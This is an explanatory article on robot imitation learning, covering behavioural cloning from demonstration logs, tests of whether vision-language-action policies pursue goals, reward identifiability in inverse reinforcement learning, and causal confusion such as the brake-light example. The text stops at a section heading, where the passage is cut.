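# Causal confusion and goal inference in robots trained on recorded demonstrations

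## What does it mean for a robot to learn from logged demonstrations?

Behavioural cloning teaches a robot by example. A person steers the robot through a task, often with a handheld controller, while a computer records the sensor readings and the commands that the robot received. Engineers train a neural network to predict the commands from the readings, then let the network control the robot. This network is called a *policy*, a function from sensor readings, and often a written instruction, to actions. The *demonstrator* (many papers say "expert") is the person or program whose actions the policy copies. A *rollout* is one run in which the policy controls the robot. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behavioural cloning to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The general-purpose robot policies of recent years still rely largely on this method.

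When a robot trained on recorded demonstrations picks up cup after cup, its success doesn't show what it learned. The policy may have learned what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, or it may depend on cues that happened to accompany the right movement, such as the usual spot on the table or the look of the room. The two kinds of policy behave alike on a familiar table and differ only when something changes.

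### What a log contains

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public collection of about 76,000 successful demonstrations, which 50 people at 13 institutions recorded on the same model of seven-joint arm. The system stored data 15 times a second: images from three stereo cameras (two beside the table and one at the wrist), joint positions and velocities, the gripper's pose and finger opening, and the operator's command. Logs from cheap desktop arms contain similar data. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded images from two cameras, six joint positions and the commanded actions at 30 frames a second.

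Suppose a 16-second episode in the DROID format, with 240 time steps, shows an arm picking up a cup. The operator is still getting ready during the first second, so the first fifteen rows of the log are nearly identical, with the arm at rest, the gripper open and a command to stay put. The commands then move the gripper left and down, and the joint readings follow a moment later. Around step 100, the wrist camera shows the rim of the cup between the fingers, and the gripper command switches from open to closed. The measured opening shrinks to the width of the cup and stays there, although the command is still to close. The next commands move the gripper up, the cup rises in the images, and the recording ends.

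Nothing in these rows marks the cup as the goal. It is a patch of pixels, like the lamp and the edge of the table. Any language instructions may be added after the recording. In DROID, a program picked a task at random from a list the operator had entered for the scene, and crowd workers later wrote up to three instructions for each episode. An instruction such as "Pick up the cup" therefore describes a finished episode and was written by someone who did not perform it.

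The operator also marked whether the attempt had succeeded. About 16,000 attempts failed, and the public release includes them separately. Engineers who train on such data often drop the failures. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a filtered version of DROID with 74,604 successful episodes and no long pauses, which would remove the fifteen idle rows above. The outcome of an episode is used only to decide whether it enters the training set.

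### What cloning optimises

Write o for the observation (camera images and joint readings), ℓ for the instruction, a for the action the demonstrator took, and θ for the adjustable numbers in the network. Behavioural cloning looks for

min over θ of E[ −log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ],

where the average E runs over the recorded demonstrations and π_θ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action. For a choice among discrete actions, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. If the policy instead outputs a bell curve of fixed width σ around a predicted action μ, the penalty becomes ‖a − μ‖²/2σ² plus a constant, and cloning reduces to least-squares curve fitting. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, write the objective for an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once and executes wholly or partly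 before the next observation. Diffusion and flow-matching policies train on a relative of this likelihood: a program adds noise to recorded actions, and the network learns to remove it.

The average penalty is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the demonstrators' behaviour, or how much their actions vary in a given situation, which training cannot reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action frequencies and the policy's, which is zero when the two match. In each recorded situation, an ideal policy therefore takes each action as often as the demonstrators did. The average has no term for situations missing from the data, so if the demonstrations never include a cup on the far side of the table, what the policy does with one there depends on how the network extrapolates.

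Much current work tries to improve that extrapolation by starting from a network pretrained on large collections of images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a system that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly generates control commands. The usual design joins a pretrained vision-language model to a part that produces actions. Google DeepMind's RT-2 trains jointly on internet data and robot demonstrations and outputs actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. OpenVLA is an open-source model that follows the same pattern, with training data pooled from many robots. Physical Intelligence's π0 adds an "action expert" to the vision-language model, which uses flow matching to turn random noise into a whole action chunk. Its successor, π0.5, has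 a higher level that generates action tokens and a flow-matching controller below it.

Pretraining may change how a policy extrapolates, but the cloning objective still contains no reward. It also omits the consequences of the robot's own actions, because the robot does not execute the actions the policy predicts during training. The next image in the log is always the one that followed the demonstrator's command. For a policy that predicts one action at a time, shuffling the 240 rows of the cup episode among the rows of every other episode leaves the total penalty unchanged. The penalty for a two-centimetre error is the same in mid-air as at the rim of the cup, where the error would knock the cup over.

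### Why a low error can go with a bad rollout

Engineers commonly keep some demonstrations out of training and measure the prediction error on them. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training data, but it tests the policy only in situations that demonstrators brought about. In a rollout, the policy's own actions determine what the cameras record next. A reach that ends slightly low therefore produces an image unlike any in the log, and small errors can grow. This is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts.

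Held-out demonstrations also contain the same accidental correlations as the training set, so a policy still scores well on them if it relies on something correlated with the demonstrator's action rather than on the action's cause. The resulting failure is called *causal confusion*. In the video game Pong, de Haan and colleagues found that a policy whose input showed the previous action had a lower held-out loss than one without it, but played worse.

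Cowling measured the gap between held-out error and task success on a real arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He compared 82 trained networks from four policy designs in 930 rollouts. Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut recordings had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Some of that contrast arises because he scored the designs over different numbers of future steps, and errors grow at later steps. The mismatch remains in the one pair he scored over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations each, the small VLA SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

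The main problem was that the arm never moved, which happened in 96% of rollouts of Diffusion Policy trained on uncut recordings. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always started moving eventually. Worse, the idle rows at the start reward a policy for holding still. When Cowling cut those rows from the training data, success in matched runs rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Among SmolVLA rollouts that did start, lower error correlated strongly with higher success (rank correlation −0.81), so the error measure is still useful. These figures come from one task in one laboratory, and the light was dimmer than in the recordings, which caused part of the failure to start.

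### Three things called a goal

Neither training loss nor held-out error, then, shows what goal a policy has learned. Writers on robot learning also use the word "goal" for different things. In the plainest sense, it means the instruction, such as "Pick up the cup." The instruction is an input to the policy, like the camera image, and a policy can receive it without acting on it.

A goal can also be a pattern of activity inside the policy's network that the arm's destination depends on. A network can encode information that has no such effect on its actions, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read a fact from the network's activity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports probes that recovered the link between words and objects with over 99% accuracy in faulty policies. These policies encoded the right object but could still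 make the wrong movement, because the fault was in the later pathway to action.

The demonstrator was also pursuing a reward, meaning whatever made one outcome better than another to them. It might include keeping the cup upright, protecting the gripper, or finishing the session's quota. Hardly any of this appears in the instruction, and a representation that steers the robot need not match this reward.

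Watching a policy can provide evidence about what steers it without revealing the demonstrator's reward. A workable behavioural standard is *goal pursuit*, which means continuing to bring about the same outcome when a change in the situation requires different movements. A thermostat meets this standard to a small degree, so meeting it does not imply wanting or understanding.

### Four tests of goal pursuit

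Three of the tests are what researchers call *out-of-distribution tests*. Each changes something outside the policy that, in the training data, either stayed fixed or varied together with something else. The remaining test changes the network's internal signals.

The simplest test is to move the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, did this in LIBERO, a simulated collection of manipulation tasks. They swapped the requested object with another, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed, which indicates where the arm was heading better than overall task success does. Five of six VLAs closed at the object's *training place*, its location in the demonstrations, in 796 of 800 episodes. π0.5 closed on the moved object in 42 of 200, but some of those hits may have been coincidental, because in two of the five tasks the object now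 stood where the policy had learned to grasp something else. Without those cases, the count fell to 29. In another set of scenes, π0 reached 42.5% of targets that had moved less than 20 cm and none that had moved further. Large moves are the stronger test, because a short move may require only a visual correction at the end of a familiar reach.

Another test keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction. A policy that relies on the scene will continue with the old task, as OpenVLA-OFT, a tuned version of OpenVLA, did in all 100 episodes that Zhang and colleagues ran. But responding to the new instruction isn't enough to show that a policy is pursuing the requested object. In 197 of 200 episodes, π0 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, although the object was now elsewhere in the scene. The new instruction had led it to recall a familiar location. The test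 therefore needs to place the object away from its training location, because otherwise a policy that pursues the object and one that recalls its location would move the same way. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) uses a harder variant that switches the instruction to another object or skill in the middle of an episode.

Disturbing a robot midway through a task shows whether its behaviour depends on how the task is going. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes trials in which the simulator holds the gripper open for about a second just as the grasp begins. *Imagining Recovery* includes knocks to the arm and forced drops of the held object, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes a sudden shift of the robot's joints. A policy that merely replays a sequence would lift an empty gripper and carry on. Recovery is harder to interpret, because demonstrators also fumble and retry, and a policy can copy a retry like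 any other movement. The baseline policies in *RePO-VLA* trained only on successful demonstrations so that a low recovery score could not come from copying faulty actions, but this also left them no recovery episodes to copy.

A policy that fails after a disturbance might have failed anyway, so its performance has to be compared with undisturbed runs. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 pairs of simulated rollouts for each of fourteen policies. The two rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and the same actions up to a chosen moment, when the researchers changed one of them, for example by moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. These changes lowered every policy's success rate, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The size of the drop does not by itself show how far a policy fails to pursue the goal. The policy may be incompetent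 under the new camera view, or may still be executing a chunk of actions that it predicted before the change, though more frequent observation did not close the gap. And π0.5 still succeeded in 65.7% of the changed rollouts, compared with 79.7% of the unchanged ones.

The last test is a *causal intervention* on the network itself. Intervening on a variable X, written do(X), means setting it from outside and observing what changes. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues used this to separate two routes by which an instruction influences π0.5. The object's name can affect how the network processes the image, which then guides the action, or the words can affect the action directly. Blocking the route through the image cut reaches to moved targets from 29 of 200 to 0. Blocking the direct route raised them to 64, and in the original scenes it left 199 of 200 reaches intact. The same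 words had been directing the arm both towards the object and towards its old position, which nobody could have determined from the arm's movements alone.

Some interventions on a model's internal signals give stronger evidence than others that the model represents an outcome. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of OpenVLA and π0 by activating internal directions associated with properties such as speed, but controlling speed does not show that a model represents an outcome. It would be better evidence if replacing a signal sent the arm to a different object. Zhang and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues found this in π0.5, where copying image signals from a run with another instruction could redirect the reach to the other target. A drop in performance after disabling part of a network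 is weaker evidence than a redirected reach, since almost any damage can make the network fail.

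## Can the demonstrator's goal be worked out from recorded actions?

Moving the target or disturbing the arm can test a trained policy, but the log is often the only evidence of the demonstrator's goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to recover a goal from behaviour by finding a *reward function* that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total.

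Inferring the demonstrator's reward is useful because a reward can stay valid when a recorded movement doesn't. If the cup is now on the other side of the table, a recorded reach is useless, but a reward for holding the cup still picks out a good movement, as long as the robot can plan one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any reward that fits the demonstrations is enough to imitate someone in the same environment, but predicting what they would do in a changed one may require their actual reward. Most methods for inferring a reward repeat two linked steps, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). In outline, they compute the best behaviour under the current guess at the reward, then adjust the guess to explain the demonstrations better, whereas behavioural cloning does neither.

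### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A large set of rewards can make the same recorded behaviour optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal because all behaviours earn the same total. Another reward, which always fits because it copies the log, gives a point for the action the demonstrator took in each situation and nothing for any other action.

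Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, because its margin is zero. But the preference for a wide margin is the researcher's rule of thumb and doesn't come from the recorded actions.

Even among sensible-looking rewards, many are interchangeable. Write s for the current situation (the *state*), a for the action, s′ for the state that follows, and γ for a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The demonstrator's total reward is R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can take any function Φ of the state, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, and leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. The additions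 come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided Φ stays within fixed bounds. The starting state is the same whatever the demonstrator does next, so the ranking of behaviours doesn't change. Engineers use such additions, under the name *reward shaping*, to guide a robot while it learns.

Shaping makes it harder to read a goal from a reward. Let the potential Φ be 10 when the gripper is over the lamp and 0 elsewhere, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Moving over the lamp earns 9 points. Leaving on the next step loses 10, or 9 after discounting, so the two cancel. Anyone who read this reward would think the demonstrator liked the lamp, yet it leads to the same behaviour as a reward that ignores the lamp.

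Cao and colleagues worked out how much of the reward remains undetermined when a demonstrator usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. In their *entropy-regularised* model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-term value. In a task with 20 states and 5 possible actions in each, the reward has 100 unknown values, but the action frequencies supply only 80 independent numbers because they must add up to 1 in each state. This leaves 20 degrees of freedom in the reward, however long one watches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended this kind of result to continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot arm. With a fixed start and fixed dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to), behaviour determines the reward except for shaping and changes to the reward for events with zero probability.

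### When the ambiguity does harm

Much of the ambiguity about the demonstrator's goal is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If they do, choosing the wrong one does no harm. This is usually true when the robot will work in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because most of the data sources studied in the paper contain enough information to compute an optimal policy there.

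A demonstrator's mistakes can make the goal easier to infer. Someone who never errs shows only which action is best in each state. If a demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each mistake also indicates how much worse it is than the best action. Recordings of a faultless demonstrator reveal little about states the demonstrator never enters. If operators never knock a cup over, for example, their recordings show that a spill was worth avoiding, but hardly anything about how bad it would be.

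A reward inferred from recordings can mislead a robot when the environment changes. In the lamp example, a learning program might attach the 9 points to the command "move left from rest", since in the recordings that command always brought the gripper over the lamp. If a box then blocks the way, the command leaves the gripper where it was but still receives 9 points, and the penalty for leaving the lamp never applies. A robot maximising this reward would push against the box indefinitely. Skalse and colleagues proved a more general result: wherever the dynamics differ between training and use, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any expected value. Their proof lets the reward depend on the state that follows an action as well as on the action itself. Assuming a narrower kind of reward leaves less room for this variation.

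### A cup that never moved

Robot logs often contain a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a person picks up a cup in 100 demonstrations, the cup always stands at the same place, L, and the person reaches the intended target 95% of the time. The goal might be "go to the cup" or "go to L". Each recorded reach has probability 0.95 under either goal, so the likelihood ratio after 100 demonstrations is (0.95/0.95)¹⁰⁰ = 1. The odds between the two goals are therefore the same as before the demonstrations, and more demonstrations at L would not change them.

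Suppose someone moves the cup and records another demonstration, in which the arm goes to the cup. The probability of this is 0.95 if the goal was the cup, and 0.05 if the goal was L, because going to the cup would then be an error. The odds shift by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favour of the cup. A person who started with even odds is now 95% sure that the goal was the cup. A person who started at 10 to 1 in favour of L is now at about 2 to 1 in favour of the cup, and a second demonstration like this one would bring that to about 36 to 1.

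The calculation favors "go to L" by assuming that every error would land exactly on the cup. If errors were scattered over the table, the shift would be larger. The calculation also compares only two goals. If the cup was the only red object in every recording, "go to the red thing" fits the recordings as well as "go to the cup", and will until someone records a demonstration with a blue cup next to a red bowl. A goal that depended on something the sensors missed would not be among the candidates.

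*Maximum-entropy* methods, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, are a common way of choosing among candidates. In the basic version, the probability of a whole movement rises exponentially with its total reward. The method keeps behaviour as random as possible while matching the demonstrator's average results. Let reaching the cup earn w₁ and reaching L earn w₂. In the original 100 demonstrations, the arm earns both or neither, so only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the fit. Programmers often add a small penalty on large weights, which here would split the credit equally. The method then returns a single reward, but the demonstrations do not determine the split. Once the cup has moved, reaching it earns the robot no more than reaching an empty patch of table. Cao and colleagues add that the basic version implicitly assumes the demonstrator is short-sighted and chooses each action for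 its immediate reward.

### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

Moving the cup applies the general remedy of watching the demonstrator pursue the same reward under different conditions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a researcher who can put the demonstrator in any environment. The researcher can recover a reward over d states to within an error ε using a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε). Going from a thousand states to a million at most doubles the number of environments needed.

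Cao and colleagues proved that a demonstrator's reward can be worked out from actions recorded in two environments, or in one environment under two discount factors, which set how much the demonstrator cares about the future. Each choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Changing the discount factor or the consequences of actions changes how the two combine, so a researcher can separate them by comparing the two sets of choices. If the conditions differ enough, the comparison determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any decision.

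The proof assumes that both sets of choices come from the same reward and fit the entropy-regularised model. It also assumes that the researcher knows the dynamics, the discount factors, how random the choices are, and how often the demonstrator takes each action in every state. No robot log contains all of this information. A mistake about the discount factors can also go unnoticed. In a toy task with two demonstrators, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for every pair of discount factors tried, some reward reproduced both demonstrators' behaviour. About 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. A perfect fit to two demonstrators is therefore weak evidence for a reward unless the researcher also knows how far ahead each of them was planning.

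A robot does not need to know the exact reward if every reward that fits the recorded actions leads to the same behavior in the new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a 2022 proof that rewards transfer, even when they are not fully identified, if the tables of what each action leads to are linearly independent across the training environments. Roughly, this means that no environment's table is a weighted sum of the others.

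### Telling goals from mistakes

All of this assumes that the researcher knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which maps the reward to a policy π, rationally or not, so that p(R) = π. An operator who always grasps the cup by the rim may prefer the rim, or she may want the handle but find the controller too awkward to grasp it. The recordings are the same in both cases, and in general any reward fits any behaviour if one can choose any planner.

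Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the demonstrator's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found absurd pairs among the simplest. One combines a zero reward with a planner that follows the demonstrator's policy π regardless of the reward. Another rewards whatever action π would take and uses a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to generate π, and these pairs contain little else, so no explanation can be much shorter.

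Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we take a sensible explanation of the operator, reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner seek the lowest total, the behaviour is identical and the program is only a few symbols longer. In the reversed explanation, the operator hates holding cups but plans so badly that she holds them anyway. Recording her in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed explanation fits those recordings too.

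Program length depends on the programming language, and the proofs hold only for languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and support this by pointing to the number and variety of human biases. The result about reversed rewards doesn't need this conjecture. People do infer one another's aims, and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation. An engineer can supply similar assumptions, for example that operators are trying to do the task and that their errors have no consistent direction. These assumptions seem safe for picking up a cup, but are riskier where operators share a habit, such as a detour that the controller forces on all of them.

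### Matching behaviour without settling on a reward

Some methods don't need to identify the demonstrator's true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the next car. A policy whose average features nearly match the demonstrator's then earns nearly the same reward for any weights that are not too large. Their algorithm finds such a policy even though it "may never recover the expert's reward function". The guarantee applies only in the environment of the demonstrations, because the policy's features may no longer match the demonstrator's elsewhere.

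Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the hand-picked features with a neural network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the policy's. The policy practises in the environment and earns more reward the harder its behaviour is to distinguish from the demonstrator's. Unlike cloning, GAIL therefore trains a policy on the consequences of its own actions. But its reward is only a temporary training signal. If the policy matched the demonstrator exactly, even the best discriminator would do no better than chance and would give every state and action the same score. A constant reward, like a zero reward, makes every behaviour optimal, so it could not guide a robot in a different room.

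In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared cloning, GAIL and several kinds of IRL on small simulated tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. They generated ten versions of each task, with the same reward but different dynamics, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested it on 1,000 new versions. The numbers below are the worst shortfall from the best possible total reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The ten versions differed from one another by similar amounts in an evenly varied set, while in an unevenly varied set some were close and others far apart.

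| Method | Versions demonstrated | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, algorithm picks the versions | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each version in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from a single version, inferring a reward gave worse results than cloning. GAIL did worst, which fits with its reward being temporary, since the researchers optimised a new policy for that reward in every test version. In the evenly varied set, varied demonstrations mattered more than inferring a reward. RIME, which imitates without inferring one, had a third of cloning's shortfall. That advantage disappeared in the unevenly varied set, where choosing the versions carefully helped. The tasks had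 no cameras or arms, and the simulated demonstrators behaved exactly as the IRL methods assumed, so the results probably overstate IRL's performance.

In another experiment, which used mazes, the algorithm that picked its own versions often requested demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated demonstrator then wandered evenly over the open squares, which showed that none of those squares had special value. Villin and colleagues also proved that extra demonstrations reduce only part of the error. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available versions reveal, and only a new version can reduce that part.

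### Cloning without a reward

Behavioural cloning never compares "go to the cup" with "go to L", and its average penalty is nearly the same for both. If each of the 101 demonstrations in the cup example counts as one decision about where to reach, a policy that always heads for L has an average penalty only 0.03 higher than one that heads for the cup (the logarithm of 19, divided by 101). The network can remove even that difference by memorising the one image in which the cup was moved and reaching for L everywhere else. Someone weighing only two goals learns a lot from the moved cup, but a network with millions of adjustable numbers has many other ways to fit that demonstration.

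A pretrained vision-language model has already linked the word "cup" to the look of cups, which could make a policy built on it more likely to reach for the cup wherever it is than for the place where it stood in training. But if the cup never moves in the demonstrations, they can neither confirm nor correct that tendency. Most of the VLAs in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* kept reaching for the training place, so pretraining evidently doesn't always make a policy follow the object.

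Cloning can still produce the right behaviour without the right reward. If the cup was in many different places on the table in the recordings, a policy has to track its position to predict the actions well, and within that range it will act as if the cup were its goal. It may also have come to rely on the cup's colour or the direction of the light, if either stayed the same throughout. An engineer therefore needs to know which possible goals fit the recordings equally well, and whether any of them would lead to different movements where the robot will work. For example, a policy trained only on red cups could work well for years in a canteen where all the cups are red.

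## How does a cloned policy mistake an effect of an action for its cause?

Some things in a demonstration log appear only because the demonstrator acted, unlike a cup's colour, which is there before anyone reaches for it. These traces of past actions can predict the next action better than anything the demonstrator was looking at. De Haan and colleagues use an imaginary car to explain the problem.

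Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's actions accurately, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as its cause. De Haan and colleagues regard worse performance with more information as the characteristic symptom of causal confusion.

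Such a policy can score well on a recording and still drive badly. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for twenty frames each, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in 980 frames, or 98% of them. It is wrong only in the ten frames where the driver starts to brake and the ten where the driver releases the brake. But when this policy controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light stays off.

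### Observing the light and setting it

De Haan and colleagues describe the situation as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Let X be the current observation, split into factors such as the pedestrian and the brake light. Let A be the driver's action, and let Z be the previous observation and action. Arrows run from Z to every factor in X, because a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, and pressing the brake a moment ago turned on the light. Within X, only the factors that the driver responds to have arrows to A. These include the pedestrian but not the light, which makes the light a *nuisance variable*, a recorded quantity that correlates with the demonstrator's action but does not cause it.

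The brake light and the driver's next action are still correlated because both depend on Z, which here is a pedestrian in the road. The pedestrian led the driver to brake, which turned on the light, and the driver keeps braking because the pedestrian is still there. Statisticians call a common cause of this kind a *confounder*.

In the recording, the driver brakes in 190 of the 200 frames with the light on, so p(brake | light on) is 95%. With the light off, the figure is about 1%. Suppose a mechanic rewires the light so that it goes on and off at random. The driver ignores it and still brakes in about a fifth of all frames, so p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) are both about 20%. In the graph, setting the light from outside removes the arrow from Z to the light and leaves the other arrows in place.

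Behavioural cloning estimates p(A | X) from the log. In a rollout, the policy's own actions control the light, so the light no longer reflects a driver's reaction to a pedestrian. This makes p(A | do(X)) a better basis for choosing actions. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a model that matches p(A | do(X)) everywhere must have the correct causal arrows from X to A.

### Adding the previous action to the input

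De Haan and colleagues set out to produce the confusion by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In MountainCar and Hopper, one network received the previous action as an extra number, while a comparison network received random noise in its place. In the games, one network saw a digit in the lower left corner of the screen showing the previous action, while the comparison network saw the ordinary screen. The networks in each pair had the same design and were trained on the same demonstrations.

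All the policies made almost no errors on held-out demonstrations. With more data, the comparison policies approached the demonstrator's reward. Policies that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. The Pong policy that had a lower held-out loss but played worse came from this experiment.

The score in ordinary Pong is a natural nuisance variable, unlike a digit painted on the screen. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that a policy trained on the normal screen played badly when the researchers covered the score. A policy trained with the score covered played well whether or not the score was visible. The first policy had come to depend on the score, even though the score results from earlier play and has no bearing on where the paddle should go.

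In a more realistic case, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies on 2.5 million frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. De Haan and colleagues reproduce their comparison of two identical networks, both given an overhead view of the traffic but only one given the car's recent path.

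| Input | Held-out perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" for the average penalty −log π(a | o), so lower is better. The two values correspond to a typical probability of 43% for the demonstrator's action with history and 37% without it. In the game, however, the policy with history covered about half the distance that the policy without it did, and collided nearly twice as often. An intervention here means the game's own driver took over because the car had been stuck for 30 seconds.

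Wang and colleagues had already included examples of recovery in the training data. Every 30 seconds, they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, then deleted the noisy actions and kept the frames in which the demonstrator got back on course. The gap remained, but the collision counts varied a lot between runs, and they did not attribute the result to causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues infer causal confusion from the pattern of better prediction and worse driving, which they also found in two other driving projects that gave the network a history.

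### Wrong causes or too little data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that causal confusion is the wrong explanation. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, the networks could see everything the demonstrator responded to. If the input includes the pedestrian, the light doesn't help predict braking, because the driver brakes for a pedestrian whether the light is on or off. So p(A | X) equals p(A | do(X)) when X is the whole observation. With unlimited data that covered every combination of light and pedestrian, cloning would find the right policy.

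Spencer and colleagues instead attribute the confusion to limited data or a network that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, and say that feedback makes it worse. When a policy relies on its previous action, each mistake becomes part of its next input, so if it brakes once by mistake, it brakes again.

The invented recording supports much of this argument. The pedestrian and the light disagree in only twenty frames, at the start and end of each stop, so a network that relies on the light alone loses only 2% of its accuracy. More data would make those frames easier to learn. With little data, or with a small grey pedestrian and a bright red light, a network may never learn them. De Haan and colleagues' results also fit the argument, at least in the tasks where more demonstrations closed the gap. But the argument applies to unlimited data, and an engineer with a fixed log still has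 a policy that relies on the light.

The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Spencer and colleagues would use a simulator to measure how the policy's situations differ from the demonstrator's and correct for the difference, while de Haan and colleagues look for inputs to remove. Both sides agree that the problem is really causal when something unrecorded influences the demonstrator. In that case, more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the brake-light example as such a case, with the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. Which explanation is right depends on whether the camera captures the hazard.

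### Why the log doesn't reveal the arrows

A program could try to infer from the log which inputs cause the action. Standard methods, such as the PC algorithm, check whether a factor still helps to predict the action once the past is known. If it doesn't, they rule it out as a direct cause.

De Haan and colleagues tried this check on MountainCar, where the true causes are the car's position and velocity and the nuisance variable is the previous action. They measured *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Taken alone, the two causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with the demonstrator's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the causes and 0.027 for the nuisance variable. By this check, none of the three would count as a cause, and the nuisance variable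 scores slightly higher than either true cause.

This happens because the car's last position, velocity and action determine its current position through fixed physical rules. The current position therefore adds no information to them, even though the demonstrator is responding to it. Parts of the world that change predictably or not at all are common in robotics too, such as a bolted-down table that looks the same in every frame.

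### Training every version and choosing one

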